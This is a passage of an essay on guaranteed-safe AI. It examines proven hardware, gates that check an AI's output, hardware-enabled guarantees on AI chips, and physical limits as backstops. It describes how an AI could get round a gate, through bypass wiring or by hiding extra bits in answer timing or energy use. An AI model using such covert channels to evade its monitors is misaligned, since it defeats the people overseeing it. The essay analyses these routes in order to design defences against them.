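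Ammann repeats to Hatfield-Dodds and Dickson the argument that she and her co-authors made in 2024, that guaranteed-safe AI at least makes its assumptions explicit. She says that it doesn't promise "100% safety". A model can be accurate without being exact, for example if it predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. She makes a stronger claim about verified hardware, which she lists first among the applications she hopes for and calls "required to undergird virtually any high-assurance application", from cybersecurity to protection against biological weapons. Dickson asks how anyone can know that a proof describes the machine in front of them. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication, but adds that to be really confident, people must also be able to trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

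Hatfield-Dodds was not persuaded and, in a comment, called the programme "vaporware". He said he would love to see a demonstration project, even if it meant losing a bet. He also thought that monitoring a system while it runs was an excellent idea, but would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. That objection fails for a conditional guarantee, because the monitor can detect when a condition has stopped holding. For instance, a thermometer on a chip can show that the chip has left the temperature range its proof assumes. He has a better case against the word "guarantee". One supporter, who described the approach as providing some of several imperfect layers of protection, agreed that the name suggests something stronger.

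### Safe cars, "modulo assumptions"

David Manheim shows what a guarantee might look like without proven hardware. His essay *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]* builds one up in layers:

- A verified microkernel runs the car's software.
- Engineers estimate how often the sensors fail, and add error detection and redundancy.
- Formal rules define what a car must do to avoid causing an accident.
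- A neural network drives, but simple, proven code blocks any action that would break the rules.

The rules come from *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, in which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) wanted to establish the minimum requirements for every driverless car and how to verify them.

Manheim treats the sensors as engineers usually do, through known failure rates, without requiring proof that they work. He also assumes the physics instead of verifying it, so the theorem would be that *if* Newtonian physics is correct, the car will not crash in a given situation.

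A simple calculation shows how such a theorem depends on its conditions. A car travelling at speed v, with a reaction time t and brakes that slow it at a rate b, stops after a distance of

*v · t + v² / (2b).*

A car travelling at 20 metres a second, with a reaction time of half a second and braking at 8 metres per second squared, needs 35 metres to stop, 10 before braking starts and 25 during braking. If the processor stalls for another half second, the car needs 45 metres. If the road is icy and the brakes achieve only 2 metres per second squared, it needs 110. Code that keeps a 35-metre gap from obstacles is unsafe in both cases, but the mistake about the road is much larger, and no proof about the processor would correct it.

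One commenter objected strongly to Manheim's original claim that cars following the rules would have accidents only if their sensors were wrong, citing slippery roads among other problems. Manheim answered that braking belonged to the ordinary engineering analysis he had mentioned, and added exceptions to the text for reckless pedestrians, lightning and meteors. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich argued that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because a system can't reliably judge how uncertain it should be about things it has never encountered. He proposed the phrase "provable safety modulo assumptions", which Manheim adopted in his title, and suggested measuring progress by how far researchers shrink the assumptions. Dietterich also pointed to research by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, in which the biggest threat to a complex system is often budget cuts or staff turnover at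 the organisation that maintains it, neither of which a proof about a new chip would address.

Manheim's treatment of hardware is sensible for cars, because most faults in a car are random and the owner wants the car to be safe. But he explicitly sets attacks aside when he calls estimating failure rates a solved problem. In a reply to Dietterich, he names resistance to Rowhammer and to attacks like Spectre as goals for provably safe code, and contrasts them with the much harder problem of attackers who deceive people. Code can't achieve those goals alone, because its author needs to know what the memory and processor do under attack. His method also doesn't transfer to a GPU that is supposed to restrain its owner, because the owner may be looking for faults.

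### Proving only the gate

Manheim's blocking code, Omohundro's gatekeeper and the backup arrangement in Dalrymple's Safeguarded AI plan all suggest a compromise in which engineers write proofs only for the small device that checks the AI's output. The AI itself can then run on ordinary chips.

Proving only the gate saves a lot of work, because researchers have already verified processors about as complex as the one a gate needs, and inspectors can examine a small, simple chip far more easily than a GPU. The gate also stays the same when the data centre buys new GPUs or trains a new model, so the same proof can be used for many years.

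A gate can't always be that small. Comparing a DNA order with a list is simple, but deciding whether a car may accelerate requires knowing where the obstacles are. An MIT paper on *certified control* argues that classic safety monitors are insufficient for driverless cars and proposes a different architecture, which the researchers tried in simulation and on a physical racecar.

The proof about the gate has the form "every action that the gate approves meets the specification". To conclude that every action meets the specification, one also needs

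*every action passes through the gate.*

This is a statement about the whole machine and its surroundings, so a proof about the gate's chip can't establish it. On the valve controller, it would be false if:

- a second wire, such as a debugging port, led to the motor
- the AI's computer could write directly to the gate's memory
- someone could change the command between the gate and the motor
- an operator could open the valve by hand on the AI's advice.

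For AI chips, the design for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees is meant to close such routes. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a "guarantee processor" that would monitor the AI chip from a position between it and the rest of the world, with access to all data and instructions going in and out. Engineers could put several AI chips in one enclosure with a single guarantee processor. The AI chip then needs no proof, but the enclosure and wiring have to be right for both the AI chip and the guarantee processor. The guarantee processor also has access to only some aspects of the AI chip's internal state, so it may not be able to determine what a program is doing from the traffic alone.

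An AI could also send something harmful through the gate inside an approved answer. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, so it can convey at most one bit. But a commenter noticed that the AI might also vary how long it takes to answer or how much energy it uses. If an observer can distinguish 1,024 different delays, each answer carries up to ten extra bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The gate could hold every answer until a fixed time, but its designers would have to prove that the gate's own timing reveals nothing, and they would need a separate defence against signals sent through energy use.

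### Physical limits as a backstop

Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that specifications of concepts like harm will always be incomplete, and wants hardware to limit the damage when they fail. Tegmark and Omohundro, by contrast, want proven hardware so that a specification will hold.

Part of the argument concerns whether an AI can check that it has understood its instructions. Young proves that a simplified, formal version of this task is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every case quickly. This is weaker evidence against practical checking than it sounds. Chip designers routinely use SAT solvers on problems of comparable worst-case difficulty when they compare a netlist with its RTL, because the cases they meet are usually much easier than the worst ones.

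The other part uses information theory. Let O be the truth about whether an action is harmful and S the specification's verdict. H(O) is the uncertainty about O, in bits, and I(O; S) is how much of it the verdict removes. Young's claim is that for an ambiguous concept,

*I(O; S) < H(O).*

Suppose that half of all proposed actions are harmful, so H(O) is one bit, and that the specification judges 90 per cent of each kind correctly. Its verdict then removes about 0.53 bits of uncertainty. Young proposes dividing the uncertainty removed by H(O), which gives 0.53 here, to measure how well a specification captures the concept. But this ratio is a poor measure of safety, because a specification that forbids everything permits no harm yet scores zero, since it removes no uncertainty. The list of approved DNA sequences is similar in that it rejects many harmless orders. Young's inequality therefore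 shows that a specification can't be exact, which supporters of guaranteed-safe AI accept, but it doesn't show whether a specification can be cautious enough.

The proposed backstop is a set of physical bounds on a robot's speed, force and reach that don't depend on its software. Young compares them to a circuit breaker, which responds only to the current, so persuasion can't stop it from tripping. Young presents this as a concept under development and reports no device or experiment. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other AI systems with bodies, supports the motivation for such bounds, noting that filters on an AI's text don't verify whether an action respects the limits of the robot's movement, surroundings or hardware.

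Physical limits often reduce the need for a proven processor. If a robot arm's motor is too weak to push with more than 50 newtons, that limit holds even when an attacker controls every chip in the robot. Someone still has to confirm the motor's maximum force, but that is far easier than verifying a processor. A force limit doesn't prevent the many harms that take very little force, such as those caused by pressing the wrong button.

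### Three different aims

How much proven hardware matters depends on what the guarantee is supposed to achieve.

**Blocking unauthorised computation** is the aim that comes closest to requiring proven hardware. If a regulator wants GPUs in somebody else's building to refuse unapproved programs, software alone isn't enough, because the owner can replace it. The hardware has to be trustworthy, and a proof of its digital design is the best available evidence that it will withstand an owner who can try inputs all day. A regulator could manage with less if it had inspectors in the building or only wanted to find out afterwards what the chips did. For checking past use, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) accepts an enclosure that merely shows signs of tampering, provided that nobody could tamper with large numbers of devices unnoticed. Guarantees about future use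 need an enclosure that permanently disables the chip before an attacker gets past the rules. Proven hardware is not sufficient to block unauthorised computation, because it restrains only the machines that contain it. Omohundro himself worries that small models running on mobile phones may soon be powerful enough to cause harm.

Proven hardware is necessary for a strong guarantee when a secret shares a processor with untrusted programs, because the secret's owner can't tell from the instruction set what the processor leaks. The owner can sometimes avoid this need by keeping the secret on a separate machine or splitting it between two machines. For example, a key k can be split into a random number a and a second number b = k XOR a. Either number alone reveals nothing about k, so a leak from one machine doesn't expose the key. The two machines can use existing methods to sign a message together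 without assembling the key. Proven hardware also isn't sufficient, since a chip that leaks nothing through its timing may still leak through its power supply, and the banking software on the IBM 4758 revealed its keys in its replies.

Proven hardware is often useful for preventing harm in the world, but in general it is neither necessary nor sufficient. It isn't sufficient because a chip that works exactly as specified will still carry out a bad specification. Whether it is necessary depends on whether something simpler can stop the harm. A reactor with a spring-loaded relief valve, sized for the worst pressure the plant can produce, won't burst even if an attacker takes over its controller, so that guarantee needs no proof about the controller's processor. A DNA synthesiser can't be protected by a similar physical safeguard, because a harmful sequence and a harmless one can use the same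 chemicals and the same amount of energy. Only a device that reads the requested sequence can tell them apart, so preventing harm depends on that device's chip.
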